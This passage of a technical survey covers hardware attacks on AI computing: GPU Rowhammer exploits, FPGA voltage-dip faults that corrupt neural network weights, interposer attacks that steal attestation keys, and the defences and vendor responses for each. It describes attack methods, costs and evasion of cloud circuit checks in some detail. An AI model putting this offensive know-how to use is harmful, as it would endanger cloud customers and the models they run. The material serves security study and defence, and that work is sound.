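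Crashing a GPU is much easier. With ECC on, the A6000 suffered about one uncorrectable error per hour of hammering. If a crash takes *m* hours to cause and *r* hours to recover from, the machine is unavailable for a fraction

*r* / (*m* + *r*)

of the time. With *m* at 1.02 hours and *r* at 0.3, that is about 23%, or five and a half hours a day. After less than 18 hours, the A6000 had used up the spare rows in one bank and qualified for return as defective. Lin and colleagues point out that an owner could do this deliberately to get a free replacement.

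### Memory types that researchers have tested

| Memory | Cards | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GDDR6 | A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000, RTX 3060 | Attacked |
| GDDR6 | A10, L4, L40, laptop RTX 3080 | Tested, no flips |
| GDDR6 or GDDR6X | Workstation cards of the Ada generation | Tested, no flips |
| GDDR6X | RTX 4090 | Tested, no flips |
| GDDR7 | Newer desktop and workstation cards | Unclear |
| HBM2 and HBM2e | A30, A100 | Tested, no flips |
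| HBM3 and HBM3e | Newer data-centre GPUs | Untested |

Hu and colleagues tested eight Ada cards and describe their memory as GDDR6X, while Lin and colleagues list Ada workstation cards under GDDR6. Neither team found any bit flips on these cards. Tom's Hardware reports that researchers tried GDDR7 cards without success, but neither team includes one in its results.

Lin and colleagues tested one gigabyte of memory on each of the cards where GPUThor caused no bit flips. A card as vulnerable as the A4000 would have produced tens of thousands of flips, so the test shows that the attack doesn't work on these cards in its present form, though not that their memory is safe. The A10 had no flips even though it uses the same GPU design and type of memory as the A6000. Lin and colleagues suggest that the memory chips in such cards either have a different defence or are not vulnerable.

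The A100 result is weaker evidence because it comes from GPUHammer, a much less powerful attack that found only eight bit flips even on an A6000. According to *GPUBreach*, NVIDIA warned in a security notice that the Ampere, Ada, Hopper and Blackwell generations may all be affected, which includes data-centre GPUs with HBM.

### Sharing arrangements

| Arrangement | Attack on another customer | Attack by a program the customer runs |
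|---|---|---|
| Time-slicing | Shown on a workstation | Shown |
| MPS | Possible according to *GPUBreach* | Possible according to *GPUBreach* |
| vGPU | Untested, and GPUBreach doesn't work in some set-ups | As for another customer |
| MIG | Untested | Untested |
| Whole GPU by pass-through | No other customer on the GPU | Shown on rented cards with ECC off |
| Confidential computing | Untested | Untested |

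MIG keeps an attacker away from rows next to another customer's data. But in a page-table attack, the attacker corrupts their own page table, which may be inside their own partition. Nobody has shown whether the altered entry could then give access to another partition's memory, and *GPUBreach* lists whether the attack works under MIG as unknown for now. An attacker would also need to cause bit flips on a card that supports MIG, and most of those cards use HBM.

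With vGPU, GPUBreach depends on unified virtual memory, which moves data automatically between the GPU and main memory. NVIDIA turns this feature off in some vGPU set-ups, such as when several virtual GPUs take turns on one card. Other page-table attacks may still work there, because Hu and colleagues placed page tables next to their own data using ordinary memory allocations.

With pass-through, the danger comes from programs that the customer runs. For example, code that an AI agent downloads could break out of its container through the GPU and gain root access to the customer's virtual machine, including its passwords, data and other containers.

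The driver runs inside the virtual machine, so root access there doesn't automatically give control of the cloud provider's server. Lin and colleagues tested rented cards from inside virtual machines they controlled and don't report breaking out of one. The main victim in this setup is therefore the customer who ran the untrusted program.

*GPUBreach* also lists confidential computing as unknown. A malicious program that the customer starts would already be inside the protected area.

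### What the defences cost

ECC takes up 6.25% of the memory, or 3 of an A6000's 48 gigabytes. Hu and colleagues cite a slowdown of 3% to 10% and a loss of up to 12% of memory bandwidth. TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs* reports that NVIDIA recommended ECC after GPUHammer. ECC is still worth using where the card supports it, because it raised the time needed to take over the A6000 from about a minute to four days.

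ECC and the IOMMU work best together. With both on, the only demonstrated route to root is a rare silent ECC miscorrection followed by an attack on the driver. NVIDIA could block the driver attack by making the driver check every value it receives from the GPU.

ECC also makes monitoring possible, because corrected errors can be counted. GPUThor found about 1,500 flips an hour on the A6000 under the best conditions, and a sudden rise of that size in corrected errors would be easy to notice. The counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, so an administrator needs to check it every hour rather than every few days. An automatic system that raises an alarm and removes the suspicious program would be better still.

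Not sharing GPUs between customers raises a cloud host's costs, because some GPUs sit partly idle, and it doesn't protect customers from programs they run themselves.

NVIDIA could also make page tables harder to reach by keeping them well away from user data or placing them at random. *GPUBreach* also proposes restricting the small pages that the attack uses, but this could make access to data shared between the CPU and GPU up to 256 times slower, which is too slow for many programs.

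The most thorough remedies need new hardware. Refresh management counts the activations in each bank and gives the memory chip extra time to refresh threatened rows. The GDDR6 standard already includes it, but GPUs may not use it. Hu and colleagues cite research showing that CPUs with DDR5 memory don't use the DDR5 version. Per-row activation counting tracks each row separately, so an attacker can't hide the important rows among decoys. Lin and colleagues note that how much such schemes would slow GPUs, and how much storage they would need, is still unexplored.

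GDDR7 and HBM3 chips have internal error correction, which makes bit flips harder to see and exploit. This may only delay attackers, who have already defeated internal error correction in DDR5 memory. Stronger codes could repair several flips at once but would use more storage and bandwidth.

### How much danger clouds face

Google paid the GPUBreach team a $600 reward. The paper doesn't give Google's reasons, but $600 is very little for an attack that takes over a whole machine, which suggests that Google saw little danger to its own services. NVIDIA told the team that it might update its security notice.

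Large clouds mostly rent out whole GPUs, and many of their AI machines use HBM. Nobody has reported Rowhammer flips in a GPU's HBM. GPUThor also failed on GDDR6 cards made for data centres, such as the A10, L4 and L40. A program that gains root access inside one customer's virtual machine still has to get past the cloud's own barriers to harm anyone else.

The researchers take the threat more seriously. Andrew Kwong of the GDDRHammer team calls Rowhammer "a serious threat on GPUs as well" in a statement that Schneier quotes. Gururaj Saileshwar, who worked on GPUHammer, GPUBreach and GPUThor, argues in University of Toronto Mississauga's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability* that flaws in GPUs now affect the security of AI and entire computer systems.

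Their warning clearly applies to anyone who lets strangers run programs on an A4000, A4500, A5000 or A6000 with ECC off. That includes some smaller GPU hosts, and could include universities whose students share a workstation. An attacker can take over one of these machines in about a minute, without unusual luck. For the data-centre GPUs of the largest clouds, the evidence so far supports Google's view, but it is limited to a few tests in which the attack failed on some models, with no tests on the newest.

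Lin and colleagues told NVIDIA about GPUThor on 29 April 2026, and also informed Google, Microsoft and AWS. CyberInsider reports that they kept the work secret until NVIDIA published new guidance in August. OffSeq's *New GPUThor attack defeats NVIDIA ECC protection for root access* summarises the guidance as turning on ECC and the IOMMU, monitoring memory errors and restricting untrusted programs. Only restricting untrusted programs keeps the attacker off the GPU, while the other measures make an attack slower or easier to notice.

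GPUBreach's code is already public, and The Next Web gave 15 November as the release date for GPUThor's code. Public code lowers the skill an attacker needs, particularly on the card models the researchers wrote it for. A host that still runs those cards with ECC off can no longer rely on the attacks being difficult to carry out.

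## Can a tenant disturb the power or clock of shared hardware?

A tenant can disturb a neighbour's power supply if both tenants' circuits run on the same FPGA. Researchers have used this to make neural networks fail, corrupt encryption and crash whole boards. The clock is harder to disturb, because a tenant normally has no connection to the neighbour's clock and no permission to change its speed. The FPGA attacks require a cloud provider to put two customers on one chip at the same time, which the large providers do not appear to offer.

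### How one circuit lowers another's voltage

Circuits in the same part of a chip usually draw their current through one network of wires. A transistor needs most of its current at the moment it switches, so when many circuits switch together, the demand jumps. The wires resist the current, and they also oppose any rapid change in it. The voltage therefore drops by

*V* = *R* × *I* + *L* × (change in *I* ÷ time taken)

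where *I* is the current, *R* the resistance of the supply network and *L* its inductance, which measures how strongly it opposes a change.

As an invented example, suppose a chip runs at 0.85 volts, *R* is 0.0005 ohms and *L* is 0.02 nanohenries. A tenant's circuits raise the current from 20 to 40 amperes in 10 nanoseconds. The resistance then lowers the voltage by 0.02 volts and the sudden change in current lowers it by another 0.04, which leaves 0.79 volts. If the same rise took a microsecond, the drop caused by the change in current would be only 0.0004 volts. An attacker can therefore lower the voltage more with a sudden surge than with a high but steady load.

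*PWNN* (Xu, Meschkov and colleagues, 2026) treats delay during a voltage drop as inversely proportional to the remaining voltage. If the whole logic delay follows that rule, that delay grows by about 7.6% in this example. The circuit in the earlier timing example, which needed 0.95 of its 1 nanosecond, would now need about 1.015 nanoseconds and could store a wrong value, the same error that a manual voltage glitch causes.

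During a voltage dip, the logic slows down but the clock keeps running at full speed. Rakin, Luo and colleagues (2020) explain in *Deep-Dup* that Xilinx FPGAs power their clock circuits from a separate supply to keep them reliable.

The board's voltage regulator reacts too slowly to stop a sudden surge in current from lowering the voltage. In *Adversarial Voltage Transients in Multi-Tenant FPGA Environments*, a master's thesis at Utah State University, Gerber (2025) measured a regulator that adjusts its output about 800,000 times a second, or once every 1.25 microseconds. A circuit running at 300 megahertz goes through 375 clock cycles in that time. Until the regulator responds, capacitors on the board and in the chip supply the extra current, but a large enough surge drains them.

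Most attackers create the surge by filling their part of the FPGA with ring oscillators. These are small loops of logic whose output feeds back into their input, so they flip between 0 and 1 as fast as the chip allows.

### Timing the dips with a voltage sensor

*DeepStrike* (Luo, Gongye and colleagues, 2021) assumes an attacker who knows nothing about the neighbour's network and cannot see its inputs or outputs. To time the attack, the attacker builds a sensor from ordinary FPGA circuits. It measures how far a signal travels through a chain of logic in a fixed time, which depends on the voltage. The neighbour's convolutional layers caused large voltage fluctuations, a pooling layer caused smaller ones, and the voltage was steady between layers. The attacker could therefore recognise each layer and target it.

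The victim was a small 8-bit classifier of handwritten digits on a PYNQ-Z1 development board, with a normal accuracy of 96.17%. The attacking circuits took up about 15% of the chip's logic. Dips during the second convolutional layer did the most harm, reducing accuracy by up to 14% after 4,500 of them. The same number of dips at random moments did much less harm.

The errors arose mainly in the FPGA's multiplier blocks. Designers often run these at twice the speed of the surrounding logic, which leaves them less timing margin. In a separate test, some multipliers repeated their previous result because the new one was late, and others produced values with no obvious pattern. A late product can still be added to the sum one cycle later, which may explain why layers made up mostly of long sums were less affected.

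A 14% loss after thousands of dips is small compared with the damage from Rowhammer, where one flipped bit can ruin a classifier. But an attacker needs very little information to cause the 14% loss.

### Duplicating weights on their way into the chip

Rakin and colleagues did far more damage with far fewer faults by disturbing the weights instead of the arithmetic. Many networks are too large for an FPGA's internal memory, so the accelerator fetches their weights from a separate memory chip, one small package per clock cycle. A voltage dip delays a package, and the receiver records it twice, so the copy replaces the weights that should have come next.

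In the experiment, a victim and an attacker shared a ZCU104 development board, with the attacker using about 13% of the FPGA's resources. The board's FPGA has the same structure as those in Amazon's F1 machines. In the harder version of the attack, the attacker doesn't know the network's structure or weights, but can send it images, see its output scores, and use a voltage sensor to detect when weights are moving. The sensor can detect this because moving weights takes much less power than computing with them.

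The attacker then runs a program to find the most damaging packages. It disturbs one position after another, keeps those that increase the network's errors most, and tries variations on them. On the board, this search gave the following results for ResNet-50 and for YOLOv2, which finds objects in photographs. YOLOv2 is scored by average precision, which is 1 for a perfect detector.

| Network | Target | Faults needed | Before | After |
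|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Ostriches | 26 | 73% accuracy on all images | 47%, with every ostrich misclassified |
| YOLOv2 | All objects | 30 | 0.43 | 0.06 |
| YOLOv2 | People | 20 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| YOLOv2 | Cars | 18 | 0.51 | 0.06 |
| YOLOv2 | Sandwiches | 6 | 0.41 | 0.01 |

Faults at chosen positions do much more damage than faults at random ones. On another classifier, 100 random faults lowered accuracy only from 90.2% to 90.0%, while 77 chosen ones lowered it to about 11%. An attacker who knows the network can search for positions on a copy and may need fewer faults. A single duplicated package reduced the accuracy of MobileNetV2, a compact classifier, from 71% to 0.2%.

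An attacker without a copy of the network has to send many queries during the search, which a provider could notice. The program tries at least 100 candidates for each fault it selects, and ResNet-50 took 0.588 seconds per image on this board. Finding 26 faults would take about 25 minutes with one image per candidate, or more than ten hours and 65,000 queries with 25 images per candidate. The accelerator loads the weights again for every image, so the attacker has to repeat the faults each time. Once the attacker stops, the network recovers without anyone reloading the model.

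Rakin and colleagues found that keeping the three most sensitive layers of a small classifier inside the chip raised the number of faults needed for a successful attack from 14 to 29. Sending the weights in a new random order each time worked better against an attacker without inside knowledge. After 180 faults, accuracy had fallen only to 53%, compared with 11% after 28 faults without the defence. But they cite research in which such shuffling used up to nine times as much energy.

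An older attack, *RAM-Jam* (Alam, Tajik and colleagues, 2019), creates voltage dips with the FPGA's memory blocks, which have two ports that circuits can write through at the same time. Tajik and Ganji, who both worked on the attack, explain that conflicting writes cause brief short circuits, which lower the voltage and heat the chip. The faults changed weights in a neighbouring network and disturbed the logic that moves between its output classes. Luo and colleagues say the attacker has to know the network and where its parameters are stored, which they consider impractical.

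### Experiments in which the network kept working

Boutros, Hall and colleagues (2020), in *Neighbors From Hell*, tried to disturb a neural network on a much larger FPGA, Intel's Stratix 10, and failed. The network, MobileNet-V1, classified 50,000 photographs with the attack off and again with it on. The attacker had about 44% of the chip. The attack did not reduce the network's accuracy at its rated speed of 540 megahertz. Even when the team ran the network 18% faster, the strongest attack did not reduce its accuracy.

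One reason is that Intel's design software assumes slower circuits than the chip really has, which leaves a safety margin for ageing and manufacturing differences. In test circuits, this margin averaged 13% of the longest delay and ranged from 5% to 21%. The card was new, and the team expects the margin to shrink with age. Some errors occurred at higher speeds, but the network still chose the right class.

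The attack also differed from Deep-Dup in ways that favoured the victim. This accelerator stores all its weights inside the chip, so the attacker had no weight transfer to disturb. The attacker also caused the dips in a fixed rhythm, without searching for sensitive moments. The result shows that a well-built accelerator can withstand strong but untargeted dips, but it doesn't rule out a carefully timed attack on the same chip.

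Gerber's thesis is a closer comparison because it was an attempt to repeat the Deep-Dup idea on the same model of board. The victim was a standard Xilinx accelerator running an object detector and a digit classifier. Up to a certain strength, the attack did not change a single bit of any output. Slightly stronger attacks crashed the whole board within seconds, and Gerber had to power-cycle it. The outputs were correct until the crash.

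Gerber used a fixed pattern of surges, without a voltage sensor or a search for sensitive weights. This could explain why accuracy didn't change, since Deep-Dup's random faults barely affected accuracy either, but not why the outputs were identical. Identical outputs suggest that the surges caused no lasting error in the calculation. Gerber's attacking circuits took up only about 5% of the board's logic cells, and the accelerator differed from Deep-Dup's. Deep-Dup's results may therefore depend heavily on the victim's design.

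The board's own protection probably caused the crash. The main supply had shut down, and its regulator can do this when the voltage goes too high or too low, although Gerber did not prove that this was the cause. Such a crash would be an easy form of sabotage for a cloud tenant, but it would also stop the attacker's own circuits. Boutros and colleagues also crashed their card by switching on too many ring oscillators, and had to restart the entire server.

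### A neural network as the attacker

Xu and colleagues used a neural network as the source of the voltage dips instead of the target. They trained a small network whose weights and activations are all either −1 or +1, along with two input images. The network draws a normal amount of power on ordinary inputs, but nearly all its circuits switch at once when it alternates between the two images. It was built with a standard open-source tool and contains no suspicious circuits.

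Their main victim was a circuit for AES, a widely used encryption method, which shared a PYNQ-Z2 or ZCU104 board with the attacker. The attacker could ask the circuit to encrypt chosen data and see the results. An attacker can work out the secret key by comparing correct and faulty results for the same data. On the ZCU104, the team collected enough pairs of results to recover the key in less than 0.6 seconds, using five or six copies of the attacking network in the best positions.

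A shallower dip can be more useful for recovering the key. With all eight copies running, 99.5% of encryptions came out wrong, but only 1.1% had the kind of small, local error that reveals the key. With five well-placed copies, that share rose to 13.9%. An attacker who wants a particular error therefore has to limit the power used, while one who only wants to ruin a result can use as much as the board tolerates.

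This experiment provides little evidence about how well a neural network would withstand such an attack, because a classifier often still picks the right class after a single error that would make a cipher's result wrong. The experiment's implications for the checks a cloud could run on its customers' circuits are more important.

### Checking the circuits that customers submit

A cloud provider can inspect a customer's design before loading it onto an FPGA. Xu and colleagues describe how Amazon's F1 service ran the manufacturer's design checks on each submitted circuit and rejected obvious ring oscillators. These checks look for logic loops that contain no storage element. They can also flag short circuits and signals that drive an unusually large number of others.

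Such a check stops the simplest attacks, but DeepStrike's oscillators pass it because they include a storage element. Deep-Dup also worked with a similar circuit, but only 59% of attempted faults succeeded, compared with 85% for plain ring oscillators. The attacker needed 63 faults instead of 30 to disable YOLOv2 almost as thoroughly.

Boutros and colleagues avoided loops. Their circuits look like ordinary busy logic and create surges by stopping and restarting the clock to a large part of the attacker's own area. Stopping the clock is a normal way to save power, and the team points out that a customer could disturb a neighbour this way by accident.

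Cloud providers could also scan designs for known attack circuits, as antivirus software scans programs, or train a classifier to recognise harmful ones. Xu and colleagues expect their network to evade both, because it has the structure of a normal network and the harmful part is in the inputs. They did not test it against such classifiers, but their prediction is plausible, since an inspector who sees only the circuit cannot know which images the customer will send it later.

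Monitoring the voltage while the circuits run avoids this problem. *Methods for Security and Functional Safety in Reconfigurable AI Accelerators* (Meyers, 2026) uses on-chip voltage sensors to detect hardware faults while a network is running, with little overhead. Some FPGAs that include processors also have a built-in monitor that can lock the device when the voltage leaves a set range. Gerber suggests adapting it to this purpose, but notes that the FPGAs in Amazon's F1 machines lack it.

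According to Xu and colleagues, even if a cloud detects dips at the board level, it can't switch off only the attacker's part and has to reset the whole FPGA, which interrupts every tenant.

Keeping the tenants' circuits apart on the chip helps somewhat. In Boutros and colleagues' tests, the attacker needed about half of the ring oscillators to cause errors when the software mixed both parties' circuits, and about three quarters when each had a separate area. They suggest that future FPGAs give each area its own power network, which would remove the cause of the errors. Gerber proposes a simpler rule for today's chips: customers could share an FPGA only if they used designs supplied by the cloud provider, and customers with their own designs would have to rent a whole FPGA.

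### Do clouds put two customers on one FPGA?

None of these experiments took place in a commercial cloud. The researchers divided their own boards into two areas and acted as both tenants. Luo and colleagues left tests on commercial cloud FPGAs to future work, and Rakin and colleagues wrote in 2020 that clouds did not yet let multiple customers use one FPGA at the same time. Boutros and colleagues likewise describe Amazon's F1 as renting each FPGA to one tenant, while Microsoft used its FPGAs to speed up its own services.

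More recent sources differ on whether clouds let customers share an FPGA. Gerber states in 2025 that such sharing is "not yet commercially available", while Xu and colleagues, in 2026, name Amazon's newer F2 machines and Microsoft's Azure as examples of a shared environment. Gerber addresses the question directly, whereas Xu and colleagues mention the two services as background and ran their experiments on development boards. A cloud can also serve many customers from the same data centre without putting two on one chip. Most likely, large clouds still rent out whole FPGAs in 2026, and no other customer's circuits are on the chip to lower its voltage.

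FPGA makers already support loading a new design onto part of a chip while the rest keeps running, which a cloud would need in order to share the chip between customers. Sharing would let clouds fill chips that one customer leaves half empty. The attacks are a good reason not to introduce sharing without better protection, but most customers are not exposed to them now.

A customer with a whole FPGA can still load an attacker's circuit unknowingly, because companies often buy ready-made circuit designs and combine several on one chip. Tajik and Ganji describe an attack in which one of these designs hides a power-wasting circuit that disturbs the neural network beside it. Because the attack doesn't require a second tenant, it could happen in an edge device as well as in the cloud. The attacker has to get the design into the product first, so the buyer's best protection is to choose suppliers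 carefully and test what they deliver.

Separate power networks inside a chip do not fully isolate its parts if the board feeds them from the same supply. This is the case on the ZCU104, where the FPGA and the built-in processors have separate networks in the chip but share one supply on the board. Gerber points out that a surge in the FPGA could therefore affect software running on the processor. Xu and colleagues think an attack could in theory reach another chip on the same board this way.

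### Changing voltage and clock speed by software

Software can also cause timing faults through a processor's energy-saving controls, by setting the clock too fast for the voltage or the voltage too low for the clock.

CLKSCREW (Tang, Sethumadhavan and Stolfo, 2017) caused faults in a phone by disturbing its processor's power and clock. The attacker needed control of the operating system's kernel and used the faults to break into a protected area that the kernel cannot read. Plundervolt, disclosed in 2019, lowered the voltage of Intel processors to cause errors inside secure enclaves. It required administrator rights on the computer itself, and Intel responded with updates that can disable the voltage control.

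A cloud tenant starts with far fewer rights than either attack needs. They may administer their own virtual machine, but normally only the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines, can change the physical processor's voltage settings. Tajik and Ganji warn that attacks of this kind could disturb a neural network in another virtual machine on the same processor. To do that, a tenant would first have to break out of their own virtual machine, after which they could usually alter the network directly.

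GPUs have similar controls. Tajik and Ganji noted that most of these attacks had been shown only on CPUs, and suggested that a GPU's unpredictable scheduling might make faults hard to aim. *Lightning* showed that software can cause faults in a GPU despite this. A program in a container normally lacks the administrator rights needed to change a GPU's clock or power settings. A tenant who has a whole GPU by pass-through may have those rights, within the manufacturer's limits, but no other customer is using that GPU.

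The operator controls the power and clock settings on every server, so software-induced faults matter more to customers who rely on confidential computing to protect them from the operator than to those who worry about another tenant.

### From one chip to the power grid

The servers in a data centre also share a power supply, and a tenant with many GPUs can change the load on it. GPUs that train one model together tend to compute at the same time and then wait while they exchange results, so their power use rises and falls together. A tenant could deliberately produce the same pattern with a program that runs without special privileges.

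The size of the power swing depends on how many GPUs the tenant rents. Suppose each GPU draws 500 watts more when computing than when waiting. A thousand GPUs then change the load by 0.5 megawatts, which is 0.5% of a 100-megawatt data centre and 0.001% of a grid that supplies 50 gigawatts. With 100,000 GPUs, the swing would be 50 megawatts, enough to affect the local power network. Very few customers can rent that many, and the cloud provider would know who they were.

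A smaller load could have a larger effect if it rose and fell at a frequency at which the grid tends to oscillate, much as well-timed pushes build up a swing's motion. Batteries and capacitors in the data centre would counteract this by smoothing the load before it reached the grid.

Any claim that a tenant could disturb a grid therefore needs evidence of both the change in load the tenant can cause and the grid's response to it. Researchers can measure the change in load on GPUs they have rented. They can't safely try to destabilise a working grid, so they normally have to simulate its response, and the result depends on their assumptions about the grid, the smoothing equipment and the other customers' loads.

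## What if the attacker can touch the server in the data centre?

Anyone inside the data centre can reach a cloud server. Technicians replace its memory modules, contractors repair it, and a manufacturer, a shipper and perhaps a reseller handle it before it arrives. A customer is safe from physical attack only if the operator keeps strangers out and all of these people are honest.

Large operators are good at keeping strangers out. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual, describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control at Google's data centres, but these measures don't protect the customer from the operator.

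### A protected machine with a GPU

Confidential computing is meant to let customers use a server without having to trust its operator. The customer's programs run in a confidential virtual machine, and the processor encrypts that machine's memory with a key that the operator's software can't read. Intel's version for servers is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. An older Intel feature, SGX, protects parts of individual programs instead of a whole virtual machine.

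NVIDIA added confidential computing to its GPUs with the H100, but the GPU's protection depends on the CPU's. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, by Gu, Valdez and colleagues, the confidential virtual machine holds all the sensitive code and data before they go to the GPU, so anyone who breaks into that virtual machine also defeats the GPU's protection.

An attacker can tap PCIe, the standard connection that carries data between the processor and the GPU. The survey *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) describes an attack that recorded this traffic and used it to rebuild a neural network with the same parameters. In confidential mode, the virtual machine and the GPU agree on secret keys when they start up. The sender encrypts the data and puts them in an unprotected part of main memory, and the receiver collects and decrypts them.

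*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains how this encryption resists an attacker with access to the wires. The encryption uses a number that changes with each message, so the same data look different every time. Each message also carries a tag computed with the secret key, which lets the receiver detect any alteration. Both sides count messages, so replaying an old one fails. However, traffic between the GPUs is unencrypted in servers that give eight Hopper GPUs to one customer. The newer Blackwell generation encrypts it.

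Before sending anything secret, the customer asks for an attestation, which is a statement signed by the hardware about what it is and what it runs. The processor's statement covers the software in the virtual machine, and that software checks a second statement from the GPU. The GPU signs with a key that depends on a secret burned into the chip during manufacture. Neither statement proves where the server is or who can open its case.

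### What NVIDIA promises

The threat model in NVIDIA's August 2025 white paper covers "basic physical attacks" but excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" and denial of service. Basic attacks include those that use an interposer, a small board placed between a processor and its memory or on another connection. One of the paper's stated goals is to prevent an interposer from leaking data or code from PCIe or from DDR memory, the kind in the server's memory modules.

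Denial of service has to be out of scope, because an operator can always switch the server off. The keys disappear when the GPU resets, so cutting the power doesn't expose them.

The promise about DDR memory is harder to keep because NVIDIA doesn't make that part of the system. Nertney and Mandakolathur rely on the processor makers' protection for data in main memory. Two months after this version of the white paper came out, a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed that an interposer could bypass that protection.

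### How encrypted memory gave away a key

The attack, TEE.fail, works because server processors encrypt memory deterministically. The encrypted block that crosses the wires is

*C* = *E*(*K*, *a*, *P*)

where *K* is the key, *a* the memory address and *P* the data. Nothing else goes into the calculation. If a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the same *C* appears twice. An observer can't decrypt it but can tell that the two values are equal.

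Knowing whether two ciphertexts match can reveal a lot when few values are possible. If a program only ever stores "yes" or "no" at some address, an observer who has learned the encrypted form of each can read every later answer.

Signing a document can create the same weakness. The program works through a secret number a few bits at a time, looking up a value in a precomputed table for each group of bits. With groups of four bits, the table has 16 entries, and a 256-bit number takes 64 lookups. An observer who can match every encrypted lookup to a table entry learns four bits each time, and eventually the whole number. In the kind of signature that Intel's attestation uses, that number and the finished signature are enough to calculate the signing key.

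In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues extracted an Intel attestation key this way from a single signing operation. They built their interposer for less than $1,000, using parts from second-hand marketplaces and an outdated signal recorder. An earlier estimate for such equipment was about $170,000.

The attack is harder than its price suggests. Intel's protection needs at least eight memory modules, with 16 channels in total, and the interposer could monitor only one channel. The team therefore changed the server's operating system to send the data they wanted through that channel, and controlled the protected program closely enough to record at the right moment. An attacker needs both physical access and administrator rights on the host. The server's operator or owner has both, but a technician with only physical access would need an accomplice with administrator rights.

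The stolen key came from a server that passed Intel's checks as fully up to date. With the key, the team could sign false statements that an unprotected program was running in a protected machine. They also extracted signing keys from a confidential virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors. AMD had added a feature that hides encrypted memory from the operator's software, but it doesn't hide the signals on the wires.

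### Borrowing another computer's GPU

Chuang and colleagues also passed NVIDIA's attestation without breaking into a GPU, by presenting the attestation report from a GPU in a different computer as their own.

This worked because the check on the GPU depends on the check on the processor. The customer trusts the virtual machine because of the processor's statement, and relies on that machine to check the GPU. An attacker who can forge the processor's statement can therefore substitute their own software for the software that should check the GPU. The GPU's statement is still genuine, but it describes a GPU that isn't doing the customer's work.

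The team demonstrated this on two applications, one that runs programming notebooks and one that serves a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's check while running without any protection. An operator who did this could read the customer's prompts, copy the weights or secretly run a different model, without causing a fault.

### Attacks that read and attacks that alter

Two other interposer attacks became public shortly before TEE.fail, in September and October 2025. WireTap was by much the same team as TEE.fail, and Battering RAM came from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham.

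| Attack | Memory | What the interposer does | Cost | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Reads | Under $1,000 | SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Reads | Under $1,000 | SGX and TDX attestation keys, signing keys from an AMD confidential machine |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Redirects reads and writes | Under 50 euros | Ability to read and change memory that SGX protects |

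WireTap and TEE.fail are side-channel attacks, so they don't change memory themselves, although a forged attestation statement may later let the attacker change anything in it. Of the three attacks, only Battering RAM tampers with data directly, as a fault does.

The interposer creates aliases, which are different addresses that lead to the same physical location in memory (Sakurai, 2026, *TEE Anchor*). The processor treats these addresses as separate and lets the attacker use one of them. Whatever the attacker writes there also appears at the protected address.

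The same Leuven group had used aliases in a 2024 attack called BadRAM. Intel and AMD responded with software fixes, including a check for aliases when the server starts. Battering RAM evaded that check, according to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026). KU Leuven quotes Jo Van Bulck, one of the researchers, as saying the attack needs only "limited physical access to a server's motherboard".

An alias gives the attacker far more control than a pulse from a coil, because the attacker can choose the address and, on SGX, the data written to it.

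An attacker with cruder methods might still cause an ordinary fault in encrypted main memory. On the edge boards in *FATCAT*, changing any part of an encrypted block turned at least 16 bytes into random data, which is eight weights in a 16-bit model. On a server, the same kind of fault could damage a model in main memory before it is sent to the GPU. The tag on the PCIe link wouldn't reveal the damage, because the sender would calculate the tag from the damaged data. There is no public report of anyone trying this on a confidential server.

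### The processor makers' reply

Intel and AMD both say they never promised to stop these attacks. Intel (2025) says its memory encryption offers limited confidentiality against physical attackers and no protection against tampering or replay. It therefore did not list WireTap or Battering RAM as vulnerabilities, and its security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position on the newer attack. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) rules out a fix on the grounds that SEV-SNP doesn't cover physical attacks.

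That answer is fair for a customer who trusts a large cloud provider's physical security and wants protection from software attacks, but poor for one who bought confidential computing in order not to trust the operator. It also fits poorly with NVIDIA's stated goal, because NVIDIA considers interposers on DDR memory basic attacks, while the companies whose processors its GPUs rely on consider them out of scope.

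Intel recommends an optional integrity mode against memory aliases, available on its fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors. This should help against Battering RAM, but it can't stop TEE.fail, which reads memory traffic without altering it.

The obvious fix for TEE.fail is to mix a changing number into memory encryption, as NVIDIA does on the PCIe link. Intel's older chips for personal computers did this, but they protected only 512 megabytes. Servers protect up to a terabyte, and storing and checking a number for every block would take up memory and slow the server. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel says an update can't change the encryption circuit in existing processors. As of 2026, Sakurai considers waiting for a hardware fix unrealistic.

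### Proving who owns the server

Since nobody can repair the encryption soon, defenders have turned to checking who controls the machine. Every processor has a unique identity number, which appears in its attestation or the accompanying certificates. A cloud company can sign a list of the processors in its buildings, and the customer can then check that the processor that produced the attestation is on the list.

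A key stolen from a server outside the data centre doesn't defeat this check, because Intel's certificate ties the key to that server's processor. Sakurai built a tool that works with Intel, AMD and Arm processors and adds about 5 milliseconds to each verification on the Intel systems. AMD already has a similar scheme for registered cloud providers.

Intel has probably released its own version, Platform Ownership Endorsements, to customers. Sakurai, writing in September 2026, says that Intel ships it with its attestation software. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* says that the tools were not yet available, but that essay seems to be from earlier in 2026. But the essay also calls for the attestation itself to include the owner's signature, which Intel had described only as a future step.

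All of these schemes assume an honest owner. Sakurai excludes attackers who can access the organisation's own servers through bad management or tampering before delivery. A dishonest technician at a well-known cloud provider would still have access to a processor on the approved list.

An attacker does not always need to open the server. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors that extracts the secret seed behind their attestation keys. The attack first exploits a flaw in how the processor decrypts its firmware, then weak access controls on the fuses that hold the seed. An operator could do this without buying an interposer or being seen on the data centre's cameras.

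### Is memory inside the GPU package safer?

The H100 keeps its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) inside the same package as the GPU, so an attacker has no memory slot for an interposer and no exposed connection to probe. They would have to open the package and reach the wiring inside it.

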